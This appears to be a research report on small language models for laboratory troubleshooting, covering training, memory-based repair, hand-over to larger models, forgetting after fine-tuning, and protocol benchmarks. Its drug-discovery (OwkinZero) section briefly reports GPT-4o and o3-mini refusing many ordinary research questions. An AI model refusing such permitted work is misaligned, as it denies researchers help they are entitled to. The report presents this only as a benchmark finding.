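The training set, SciRecipe, consists of questions and answers that GPT-5 Chat produced from published protocols. Another model reviewed them, and doctoral students checked the results. Two of the eight kinds of task are summarising a protocol and breaking it into steps. The other six cover looking up settings, planning, troubleshooting, coping with missing equipment, changing the scale and working safely.

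Training had three stages. Thoth first learned from the text of protocols, then imitated example answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with the same group comparison that Sana and colleagues used. The reward was much more detailed than right or wrong. Thoth had to list each step as an action, the things it acts on and the settings, and then write the same steps as ordinary sentences. If the two versions didn't match, it earned nothing. Otherwise:

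Reward = step-count score × (order score + content score)

Suppose the reference answer has four steps: harvest the cells, break them open, spin them in a centrifuge and measure the product. An answer that leaves out the centrifuge step still gets full marks for order, but its step-count score falls from 1 to 0.71. An answer that includes all four steps but lists the centrifuge step before the step that breaks the cells open scores 0 for order. The content score depends on how closely the materials and settings match those in the reference, and on whether each step is in about the right place.

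Sun and colleagues then tested the models on questions from 400 other protocols, using similar measures and several that compare wording. The table shows the average of all nine measures, followed by three results for the troubleshooting questions alone. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | All tasks, average | Troubleshooting, average | Troubleshooting, same number of steps | Troubleshooting, content of steps |
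|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoth | 52.1 | 46.9 | 53.7 | 29.9 |
| Thoth-mini | 51.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 34.3 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.2 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 17.6 | 1.8 | 17.9 |

Thoth had the best average score, and the best untuned model, ChatGPT-4o, averaged 48.4. GPT-5 did worse than the untuned 8-billion-parameter model, which is a reason to doubt the measure. Across all tasks, GPT-5 gave the same number of steps as the reference only 19% of the time, and a longer answer loses points even if it would work.

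A soil test example shows the problem. The test requires hanging a basket in water, and the question is how to adapt it to smaller vessels when the usual 1,800 ml vessel is unavailable. The four-step reference answer is to measure out 1,800 ml of water, put it in "an alternative container", hang the basket in it and set the balance to zero. Grok 4 gave ten steps, including cleaning the vessel and recovering the residue. Sun and colleagues cite this as a case of a reasoning model overcomplicating things. But the reference answer includes no way to fit 1,800 ml into a smaller vessel, so an answer could match it perfectly without solving the problem.

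### Does writing a procedure show the ability to diagnose one?

Learning a procedure well helps with diagnosis. The real experiment may have departed from the protocol at any step, so a model that has learned the protocol can list candidate causes. To choose among them, it also needs information about how often each step goes wrong and what the result looks like when it does. A protocol that describes only the successful experiment doesn't include this information.

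Thoth's troubleshooting scores are consistent with this. Troubleshooting was the weakest of its six problem-solving tasks. Thoth's lead over DeepSeek-V3 came largely from giving the expected number of steps in the expected order, while DeepSeek-V3 scored a point higher on the content of those steps. That difference means little with only about 50 troubleshooting questions, but it gives no sign that Thoth was better at finding causes. The score is also based on comparing lists of corrective steps and doesn't separately measure whether the model named the right cause.

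The troubleshooting examples in SciRecipe are also a poor test of the argument from recurring failures. GPT-5 Chat wrote them from published protocols, so they are not a record of what goes wrong in laboratories, or how often.

Thoth's results on BioProBench are better evidence that practice can teach part of the skill. The untuned Qwen3-8B correctly judged whether a step contained an error 57% of the time, not much better than chance. Thoth was right 81% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5. Even if leaked test material accounts for some of that gain, tuning probably made the 8-billion-parameter model much better at proofreading protocols. But it had practised on about 104,000 items of exactly that kind. Automated methods can produce that many planted errors, but laboratories have to diagnose real failures one at a time.

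## The view that a small model can do it with tools, memory and people around it

A laboratory may not need thousands of diagnosed failures to get useful help from a small model. On the middle view, troubleshooting consists of several jobs, and the small model has to do only the routine ones. With the failed PCR, it could read the researcher's description, list the usual causes and ask whether the size ladder is visible. A search tool could fetch the supplier's guide and the lab's records of similar failures, and a short program could calculate which check is expected to reveal the most about the cause. A person would look at the gel. If none of the usual causes explained the failure, a larger model or an expert would take over.

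*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper, makes the general case for this arrangement. It proposes that agents, which are systems where a language model works through a task by calling tools, use small models by default and large ones sparingly. It argues that the broader understanding of large models adds little because agents break complex problems into very simple parts. That argument is weaker for troubleshooting, where deciding how to break up the problem, such as by testing the template and the reagents separately, is already much of the diagnosis.

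A small model might also divide up the work. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to coordinate a set of tools that includes larger models. The small model runs the task and calls a larger one as it would any other tool.

### Small agents trained to use scientific tools

Aviary, an open-source framework for training agents on scientific tasks, provided an early success. In 2024 its developers trained agents based on Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, to design DNA constructs and answer questions from the research literature. They used expert iteration, in which a model attempts tasks and trains on its successful attempts. After training, the agents answered each question several times and gave the most common answer. They could beat human experts and the frontier models of the time on both tasks.

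Neither task starts from an unexplained failure, and general models have improved since. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.3 scored 87.7% on SeqQA, a set of questions about DNA sequences. Tools raised scores in every model family tested on ProtocolQA2, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. Tools help large models too, so giving them to a small one won't necessarily close the gap.

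In *accelerating science at scale*, Edison Scientific, Aviary's current owner, describes connecting it to training software that can handle models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But work on compact science agents continues. *SAIL* (2026) presents an open model for literature research, scientific coding and longer investigations that is competitive with much larger open models. It has 35 billion parameters, slightly above this report's limit for a small model, but uses only 3 billion of them at a time. During its development, agents built on frontier models analysed its failures and wrote training tasks to address them. The frontier models aren't needed to run SAIL, so a laboratory could use it without sending them any data.

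### How LabCompiler repairs a protocol

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on stored cases in laboratory work. Their system turns written protocols into instructions for laboratory robots and people. Its first stage checks the protocol for mistakes before anyone runs it.

That stage is a loop of diagnosis, repair and verification. The model marks a suspicious passage and proposes the smallest change that would fix it. A verification step then compares the new version with the original to check that the change resolves the problem, leaves valid content alone and fits the other steps. If the repair fails, the model gets the original, its attempt and the criticisms, and tries again. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, the system marks the protocol as unresolved. When the available evidence isn't enough to determine what an instruction means, the system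 leaves the question for a person.

The second ingredient is a memory of solved cases. Li, Zhou and colleagues put one error into each of several hundred sound protocols, using four types of error:

- a wrong setting or reagent, such as incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C
- a missing step that a later step depends on
- a contradiction between steps, such as preparing one number of samples and later using reagents for another
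- a vague instruction, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer"

For each type of error, the system worked through 100 damaged protocols and compared its repairs with the correct versions. It then wrote general lessons, including what such an error looks like, when to suspect it and how to correct it. The model's parameters never changed. The 400 examples are far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 that *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* gives as a rule of thumb for fine-tuning a small model, and a laboratory could plausibly collect a few hundred.

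### What the loop and the memory added

Li, Zhou and colleagues froze the memory and tested the system on 2,000 other damaged protocols, 500 for each type of error. They also tested it on 259 protocols written by student teams for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, with real mistakes that experts had found and corrected. The system had to name the type of error and repair it. Two language models graded each repair as 2 (fully correct), 1 (partly correct) or 0, and the team converted the average to a 100-point scale. Biologists independently graded 30% of the responses, and their overall scores were within two points of the models'.

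| System | Artificial errors: type named correctly (%) | Artificial errors: repair score | Real errors: type named correctly (%) | Real errors: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler without memory | 66.9 | 46.9 | 54.4 | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6 | 54.0 | 76.8 | 55.5 |

On the artificial errors, the memory raised accuracy at naming the error type by 10.7 percentage points and the repair score by 7.1 points. On the students' real errors, the gains were 22.4 percentage points and 9.7 points. Lessons from artificial errors therefore carried over to real ones, although the experts had kept only protocols with one clear mistake that fitted the same four types. The larger gain in naming may partly reflect learning how those types are distinguished, so the repair score is a better measure of practical help. A repair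 score of 55.5 means that the average repair was only slightly better than partly correct.

Naming an error can also be much easier than fixing it. With the memory, LabCompiler correctly identified 93.8% of missing-step errors, but its repair score for them was only 44.4. Repairing such an error also requires working out which step is missing.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested frontier models on the artificial errors. Claude Opus 5, the best model without a scaffold (software that supplies a model with tools, memory and prompts), named 64.9% of the error types and scored 45.4 for repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, working inside the Codex coding agent, scored about 46.8 for repairs, almost the same as LabCompiler without its memory. The memory therefore accounts for nearly all of LabCompiler's lead over the best competitor. None of the frontier models had that memory, and its lessons might have helped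 them too.

LabCompiler also works on an easier problem than troubleshooting a failed experiment. The mistake it has to find is in the protocol's text, whereas a real experiment can fail because the heating block is cold, even if the protocol is correct. The criticisms in the loop come from software checks and a language model's judgement, so the system never has to choose a physical check or interpret its result. Li, Zhou and colleagues leave laboratory trials to future work.

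### Does the scaffold matter, or only the model inside it?

Some evidence against the middle view suggests that scaffolds contribute little. In one analysis of scientific agents, scaffolds accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance in performance. *BIABench* (2026), a test of analysing biological images, compared three general coding agents with three agents designed for biology, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The general agents came first or tied for first on 14 of the 16 tasks, although some of the biology agents were meant to work with a person and had to run alone. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), agents outperformed the same models used without scaffolds, but stronger models also made stronger agents. Search tools added little, apparently because they mostly returned what the models already knew.

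Defenders can reply that a store of solved cases gives a model new information, whereas a loop of prompts only makes it recheck its work with what it already knows. A record of how one laboratory's equipment has failed contains facts that no general model could have learned. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) makes this argument for software faults. It proposes searching structured records of past failures and repairs instead of unstructured text, and draws on case-based reasoning, an older method that solves new problems by retrieving similar solved ones.

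LabCompiler's results only partly support this reply. On a sample of 400 damaged protocols, the repair score rose from 40.9 with a single attempt to 47.0 with the full loop. This 6.1-point gain is nearly as large as the 7.1 points gained from the memory. The memory added something the loop did not, but the loop also helped, especially with contradictions between steps, where it added 10.4 points.

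The effect of a memory also depends on which model uses it. *REM* (2026) gave five coding agents the same memory of past work. The three weaker agents solved 1 to 4 percentage points more problems with it, but the two strongest solved fewer, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Each result comes from a single run per model, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, an average across models can hide a memory's benefit to the weaker models that a laboratory might want to run.

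### Can a small model use the memory?

LabCompiler's results come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest open models, and nobody has yet shown that a small model would gain as much from LabCompiler's memory. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. The total is 50 times this report's limit for a small model, and even the 49 billion exceed that limit. The same model both wrote the lessons and applied them. A laboratory could have a large model write the lessons once and a small one apply them every day, but the small model may struggle to use advice written by a much more capable one.

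*Agent Memory Distillation* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) studied this problem with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on software tasks such as sending email and making payments. The models benefited little from a large model's experience when it was passed on in the usual form. A lesson such as "log in first" is useless to a model that can't produce the login steps. In the lab, "run a positive control" would be equally useless to a model that couldn't specify what to put in the tube.

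Kim and colleagues therefore stored the experience in three layers: an overall plan, worked examples of each part of the task, and notes on individual tools that appear when a tool returns an error. On one test, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 14.9% to 49.4%, almost level with the larger model that had supplied the experience. The average gains across all four small models were 27.2, 11.2 and 3.4 percentage points on the three tests. These results are encouraging, but a blank gel is harder to interpret than a software tool's clear error message because it does not show which step failed.

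Very small models can also have trouble using what they look up. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models with passages guaranteed to contain the answer. On questions it couldn't answer unaided, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer only 14.6% of the time, or about 21% with more lenient marking. It also got about 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without help wrong once it was given passages. A laboratory assistant with that weakness could abandon a correct diagnosis after reading the supplier's guide.

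This problem seems to shrink as models grow, well before they reach the 32-billion-parameter limit. In *EffGen* (2026), retrieved text lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2% in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but by only 1.4% in those of 14 to 32 billion. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with filtered text than with none. A laboratory might therefore need a model near the top of the small range, or a carefully filtered memory.

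The search must also find the right case. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) measured how well search methods find past procedures with the same structure as a new task. Methods that scored 84% in familiar settings scored 59% when the objects were new. Summaries written by a language model lost only 11 points, which favours storing general lessons, as LabCompiler does, over raw records. Even so, a memory is likely to help least with unfamiliar failures, which should go to a larger model or a person.

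### Knowing when to hand over

The middle view depends on the small model passing on the right cases. Suppose it can solve 72 of every 100 failures, and a larger model solves 80% of the cases it receives. If the small model hands over exactly the 28 cases it would get wrong, the pair solves about 94. If it hands over 28 cases at random, the pair solves about 74, only two more than the small model alone.

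Those cases are hard to recognise because a model can be confident and wrong, like the PCR troubleshooter who never thought of the primers. Asking the model how sure it is would not reveal the mistake. Repeating the troubleshooting question might not either, since the model could leave out the primers every time.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) tested a separate program that estimates, before each step, whether a small model is about to make a mistake. The program uses signals such as the model's uncertainty about its own words, disagreement between repeated attempts, earlier errors in the task and the harm a wrong action could do. On 100 office tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 48% of the time alone. When it passed 30% of its steps to a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose to 69%, compared with 82% for the larger model alone.

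But passing on the same share of steps at random gave 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference runs from −0.6 to 18.8, so the program may have been no better than chance at choosing which steps to pass on. It did clearly beat a method that chose between the models once, at the start of each task. This advantage matters for troubleshooting because a routine case may start to look strange only after the second or third result.

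A late hand-over can also limit how much a stronger model helps. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheaper model start fixing real software bugs and a stronger one take over partway. Given the full record of the cheaper model's work, the stronger one recovered only 47% of the difference in quality between a pair of Claude models, and 36% between a pair of GPT models. Given the edited code without the record, it recovered 64% and 84% respectively, so the record of the cheaper model's wrong turns seems to have misled it.

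For the Claude pair, discarding the full record and starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing from it. A laboratory can't always start again, because earlier checks may have used up the sample, and it can't discard the whole record, because the record contains the test results. A note that lists the observations and leaves out the small model's theories might work better, but Ganz and colleagues did not test one.

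Starting with the stronger model and handing over to the cheaper one looks more promising than the reverse. This kept 50% of the quality difference between the two models with Claude and 79% with GPT, and cost less than using the stronger model throughout. In a laboratory, a general-purpose frontier model could plan the first few checks and a small model could then guide the researcher through them, but this would give up some of the privacy that makes local models attractive.

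A fixed rule, such as LabCompiler's limit of 12 rounds, avoids relying on the small model's confidence. A laboratory could similarly call in an expert after three checks that explain nothing. Learning when to switch can work better than a fixed rule. In *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026), a program that learned when to switch solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 137 for switching at a fixed step. Lei and Huang trained it by running both models on the same tasks from start to finish. That is easy in a simulation, but a laboratory would have to troubleshoot each failed experiment in the training set twice.

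## Whether specialised training weakens general reasoning

Training a model on one field's failures could make it worse at everything else, including recognising when a failure lies outside that field. Critics of specialised models often conflate three claims: that tuning removes abilities the models had, that the models never had those abilities, and that tuning improves performance only within the field.

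To show that specialised training weakens general reasoning, researchers have to compare a specialised model with its base model, the model its developers started from. If the base model was already weak outside the field, tuning didn't cause the weakness. BioProBench compared small biomedical models with newer general ones, so its results fit any of the three claims.

### Early evidence from card games and medicine

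*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an 11-billion-parameter model. In one task, the model had to make 24 from the numbers on four playing cards, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king can make 24 as 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 under the old rule and as 13 + 4 × 2 + 3 under the new one.

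Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. The contrast was much larger in a navigation task, where the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. The fine-tuned model probably kept giving compass directions when they no longer counted, rather than forgetting how to navigate. But reinforcement learning depended on an initial round of fine-tuning, which made the model's answer format stable enough to score.

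*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general models they were built from. The medical models had been trained further, mostly on research articles and other medical text. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The rest showed no significant difference. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), also found little improvement on questions from real clinical notes.

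BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that consistently beat its base model, which was poor to begin with. BioMistral was also among the models that did no better than chance at spotting errors in BioProBench. Tuning is therefore unlikely to have caused that score, and the base model may never have been able to spot such errors.

### What a specialist can lose

Specialised training can cause large losses in general ability. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with their base models. The eight mathematics models improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on a competition, and the eight coding models improved from 20.1% to 55.5% on programming problems. But across eleven measures of general ability, the specialised models scored an average of 33.2 percentage points lower than their base models.

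The other three models estimated the nutrients in a described meal, and one gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". On average, these models recognised that a query had nothing to do with food only 22.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for their base models. They had been trained to answer every query with nutritional values. A model trained to pick one of TeleLogs' eight causes could similarly name one of them when none applies.

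Much of the average loss therefore concerns the form of the answer. One mathematics model solved a problem correctly but wrote a capital R when told to use only lower-case letters. The two nutrition measures also make the average loss much larger. Without them, it would be about 24 points. The smallest loss was on a planning test, where the coding models fell from 77.0% to 65.9%. Planning is probably the closest of these abilities to choosing the next check, so that result is somewhat reassuring, although a loss of 11 points still matters.

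Fine-tuning can also teach a model to skip its written reasoning if the laboratory records it imitates contain only the final diagnosis. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies this problem in four small reasoning models fine-tuned on chemistry answers. One remedy it examines is loss masking, which excludes chosen parts of the output from the training score so that the model doesn't learn to leave its reasoning blank.

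*GRADE* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI tutors, reports a severe case in which one of a fine-tuned model's scores fell from 0.72 to 0.22 when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode. The model produced empty reasoning and wrote out mathematical solutions instead of labels. Before fine-tuning, switching on the same mode had made almost no difference. Richer training data brought the score back to 0.72, so the damage came from what the model had learned to imitate and was not permanent.

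### Why reinforcement learning may cost less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on unrelated tasks. With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated tasks barely changed as the model improved at its new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with a much larger drop in the unrelated scores.

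They found that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers to the new task move away from the base model's answers. The measure is called the KL divergence:

Shift = Σ p log₂(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability that the base model gives a particular answer, and q is the probability that the tuned model gives it. For example, suppose a PCR failed because the template had degraded. The base model answers "degraded DNA" 60% of the time, "bad template" 30% of the time and something wrong 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so the tuned model might give them 66% and 33% of the time and be wrong 1% of the time, a shift of about 0.2 bits. If the training records always say "bad template", supervised fine-tuning might instead produce a model that answers "degraded DNA" 1% of the time, "bad template" 98% of the time and something wrong 1% of the time. This model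 is also right 99% of the time, but it has shifted by about 3.4 bits, mostly because training suppressed a correct answer.

If this explanation is right, other training methods could also limit forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the correct labels closest to its own original answers, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own outputs. It found that supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new examples at each pass through the data, but that examples generated only by the original model were not enough.

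Training a model on someone else's explanations can make it worse even at the task it is practising. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% after fine-tuning on the set's ready-made solutions. Training it on its own correct solutions instead raised the score to 94.6%. A laboratory could apply this by having the small model write diagnoses of past failures and training it on those that name the right cause.

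Copying can also work well if the solutions are good and the model trains on them for long enough. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions that reached the correct answer. After one pass through the data, some scores outside mathematics had fallen. After eight passes, the model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Training on a set of lower-quality solutions instead reduced it to 38.4%. Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues did not train on long reasoning, which may be why their fine-tuned models transferred so badly. But weaker models gained little from the same good solutions and seemed to copy their length more than their method, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the smallest models.

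Reinforcement learning can also make a model's confidence less reliable. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a confident guess scores the same as a hesitant one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training worsens models' overconfidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, however, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, to 13.5 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 3.4 points. A laboratory that relies on the model's confidence to decide when to call an expert might therefore prefer supervised fine-tuning, or change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a score for the model's stated confidence, which made that confidence more reliable on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

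### Adapters and other remedies

Developers can also limit forgetting by restricting how much of the model changes. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction to them:

New matrix = original matrix + B × A

An original matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train, or 0.8% as many. Here, 16 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

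In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models fine-tuned for programming scored 0.509 on tests of their earlier abilities when trained with an adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned for mathematics scored almost the same with either method, 0.567 with an adapter of rank 256 and 0.559 with full fine-tuning. Longer training tended to increase forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that models trained with adapters forget less even when they learn the new task equally well, but can forget more if each training step is too large.

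Adapters therefore reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still found a substantial loss with ordinary adapters, and recovered about 4 percentage points by penalising departures from the original model. Another remedy is to mix general examples into the training data. *Finetune Once* (2025) rates this as the best existing compromise between general and specialist ability, but a resource-intensive one, because developers have to find the right mixture again for each field. It also notes that adapters learn unfamiliar fields less well than full fine-tuning does.

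Tang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The specialist answers first, and the base model reads that answer before writing its own. This kept nearly all of the mathematics models' improvement, with a competition score of 53.8%, and raised the coding models' planning score to 78.8%, slightly above the base models' score. However, every question needs two models. This is less of a burden if the specialist is an adapter, because switching the adapter off restores the base model.

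The pairing can also help a much stronger model. Adding a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model's answers to the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reduced Gemini's average error in estimating nutrients from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than either model's error alone. A small laboratory model's answers might similarly help a general model.

### Biology models before and after training

*OwkinZero*, by Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025), provides a direct test in biology of whether reinforcement learning avoids forgetting. The team assembled more than 300,000 questions about drug discovery, such as which of two genes is more active in a tumour, and divided them into eight sets. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of seven sets. The questions in the eighth set are about which of two sites on a protein a drug could bind to more easily.

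| Model | Average on all eight sets, before (%) | After (%) | Set left out of training, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 60.3 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 55.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 60.2 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 |

Both trained models easily beat the larger general models in the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average of the general models, at 59.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini refused many questions in one set, and Bigaud and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so those two averages are misleadingly low. Without that set, o3-mini would average about 61%, still far behind the trained models. None of these general models is current.

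Both models got worse on the set left out of training, and the smaller one scored not far above chance. The larger one's score fell less than half as much. Narrower training had less predictable effects. A model trained only on how drugs affect cellular pathways improved from 70.0% to 84.4% on the same binding questions, while one trained only on comparisons of tumours with healthy tissue fell to 64.3%. So training on one biological task can help or harm performance on another, and the fact that both are biological isn't enough to predict which will happen.

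To check whether the models' answers matched their reasoning, Bigaud and colleagues showed another language model only the written reasoning and asked which answer it supported. Models trained on a single set usually gave the answer that their reasoning supported. Those trained on the mixture were more accurate overall but often much less consistent. In one example, the reasoning concluded that the answer was B, "No", but the model answered A. Training on the mixture also did not clearly increase how often the judging model preferred the new reasoning to the base model's. The team calls this evidence anecdotal, partly because the judge seemed to favour assertive wording. But a researcher deciding whether to repeat an experiment needs reasons she can check, and a correct answer with unrelated reasons would be little help when the next result contradicts it.

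In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) found much less forgetting with a similar method. They generated 345,000 questions from research papers and chose about 150,000 that covered biology's subfields more evenly. Reinforcement learning on these raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 33.7% to 42.8%. Most of the gain came from questions about DNA sequences, cloning and graduate-level biology. On PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of biomedical research, the score fell from 69.0% to 68.3%.

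On ProtocolQA, the test closest to troubleshooting, the score rose from 42.7% to 46.2%, but the error ranges overlap slightly, so the gain is uncertain. In a separate comparison on 50,000 examples, reinforcement learning averaged 40.4% and supervised fine-tuning 36.2%, though fine-tuning did slightly better on PubMedQA. Fine-tuning still improved on the base model's average, so its lower average here reflects a smaller gain rather than a greater loss of existing ability.

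### When more practice starts to hurt

The amount of training matters as well as the method. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 small models on tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. The models were versions of Qwen3 (1.7 or 4 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. The team tested them both on familiar kinds of case and on molecular pathways, a disease and species that were absent from the training data.

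In the DNA task, the smallest model's accuracy on familiar cases rose from about 68% after one pass through the training data to about 90% after 16. On unfamiliar pathways, its accuracy peaked at around 73% after two to four passes, then fell back to about 68% by the 32nd. The RNA task showed a larger decline, roughly 18 percentage points from the peak. A laboratory that tested its model only on familiar failures would see steady improvement and keep training for too long.

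Reinforcement learning recovered part of the lost performance. Fesser and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model for a total of eight passes. It scored about 78% on unfamiliar DNA pathways when one to three passes of supervised fine-tuning were followed by reinforcement learning, and about 71% when all eight passes were fine-tuning. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because each of its passes takes more computing. In the protein task, adding new examples raised performance on unfamiliar species until it levelled off, whereas repeating old ones eventually lowered it.

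This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, whose models recovered with longer training. But they used larger models and general mathematical reasoning, which involves methods, such as checking one's work, that carry over to other subjects. An unfamiliar disease may involve a different biological mechanism, which a model can't learn by practising on familiar diseases. Troubleshooting failed experiments probably requires both general methods and specific knowledge. Controls work much the same way everywhere, but knowing that a particular enzyme loses activity in a particular buffer helps only with that enzyme.

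### Specialising a large model

Developers can also specialise a very capable model, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 750 research tasks written by experts. A model passed a task if its answer earned at least 70% of the available points. GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1%, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general model.

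Among the types of scoring criteria, the improvement was largest for explaining mechanisms, designing experiments, and critique or validation, which all matter in troubleshooting. The two models were practically equal at producing exact outputs, such as a DNA construct. GPT-Rosalind led by 15 percentage points on text-only tasks, but by 6 on tasks that came with files or web links. Each model gives a single answer, so GPT-Rosalind has no chance to run a check and reconsider.

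OpenAI wrote the test with Tacit Labs and also made the winning model, so independent results would be more convincing. The advantage also varies between tests. On a medicinal chemistry test, the June version of GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported by BioTender (2026) in *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a newer version.

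GPT-Rosalind's results suggest that specialising can improve scientific judgement even in a model that is already strong. They don't show whether specialising weakened its reasoning in other fields, since every task is in the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), only eligible organisations in a trusted-access programme can use the model, so it lacks the appeal of a small local model that a laboratory can download and run privately.

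### Lost, never learned or confined to the field

The evidence best supports the view that specialised models gain mainly on tasks close to their training, a narrower range than a whole field such as biology. OwkinZero's models improved on most of the tasks they practised but got worse at another task in drug discovery. Some gains did extend further. Practice on drug effects helped with some other questions, and Ren and colleagues' mathematics training improved scientific reasoning. A laboratory should expect the largest gains on failures like those in its records and should test the model on everything else.

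Comparisons with base models clearly show that specialists also lose abilities they had, but the loss ranges from less than one point on PubMedQA to dozens of points in Tang and colleagues' models. The size of the loss depends heavily on the data, the method and the length of training, so specialising doesn't inevitably lead to poor general reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually reduces the loss, although OwkinZero shows that the loss can still be large.

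It is harder to prove that a specialist never had an ability, but the ProtocolQA results are a useful hint. In Hsu and colleagues' comparison, the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored 52.8%, about 10 points above their 8-billion-parameter model before its biology training. That training closed only about a third of the gap. On these questions, the specialist trails the larger model because it started behind, so better protection against forgetting would not help it catch up.

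## How small and open models score on written troubleshooting tests

ProtocolQA is one of several written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Biology training gave an 8-billion-parameter model a small and uncertain gain on it. In each test, the model reads about a procedure or a problem and answers once, so the tests cover only part of troubleshooting. They are still useful for judging how much model size matters, because developers have run them on models of very different sizes and have given several of them to human experts.

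### Errors planted in protocols

ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from 2024. Each question describes a published protocol with a step changed or removed, and the poor result that would follow. The model has to choose the correction from a list. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI made 108 of the questions open-ended by removing the list. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also took this version. The median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus scored 54%, although OpenAI describes the planted errors as egregious. Even gross errors are evidently hard to identify from a description alone. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below the median expert, including its own o3, which did best. Other developers have since adopted the open-ended version, including xAI, whose *Grok 4.5 Model Card*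 lists it among the biology tests.

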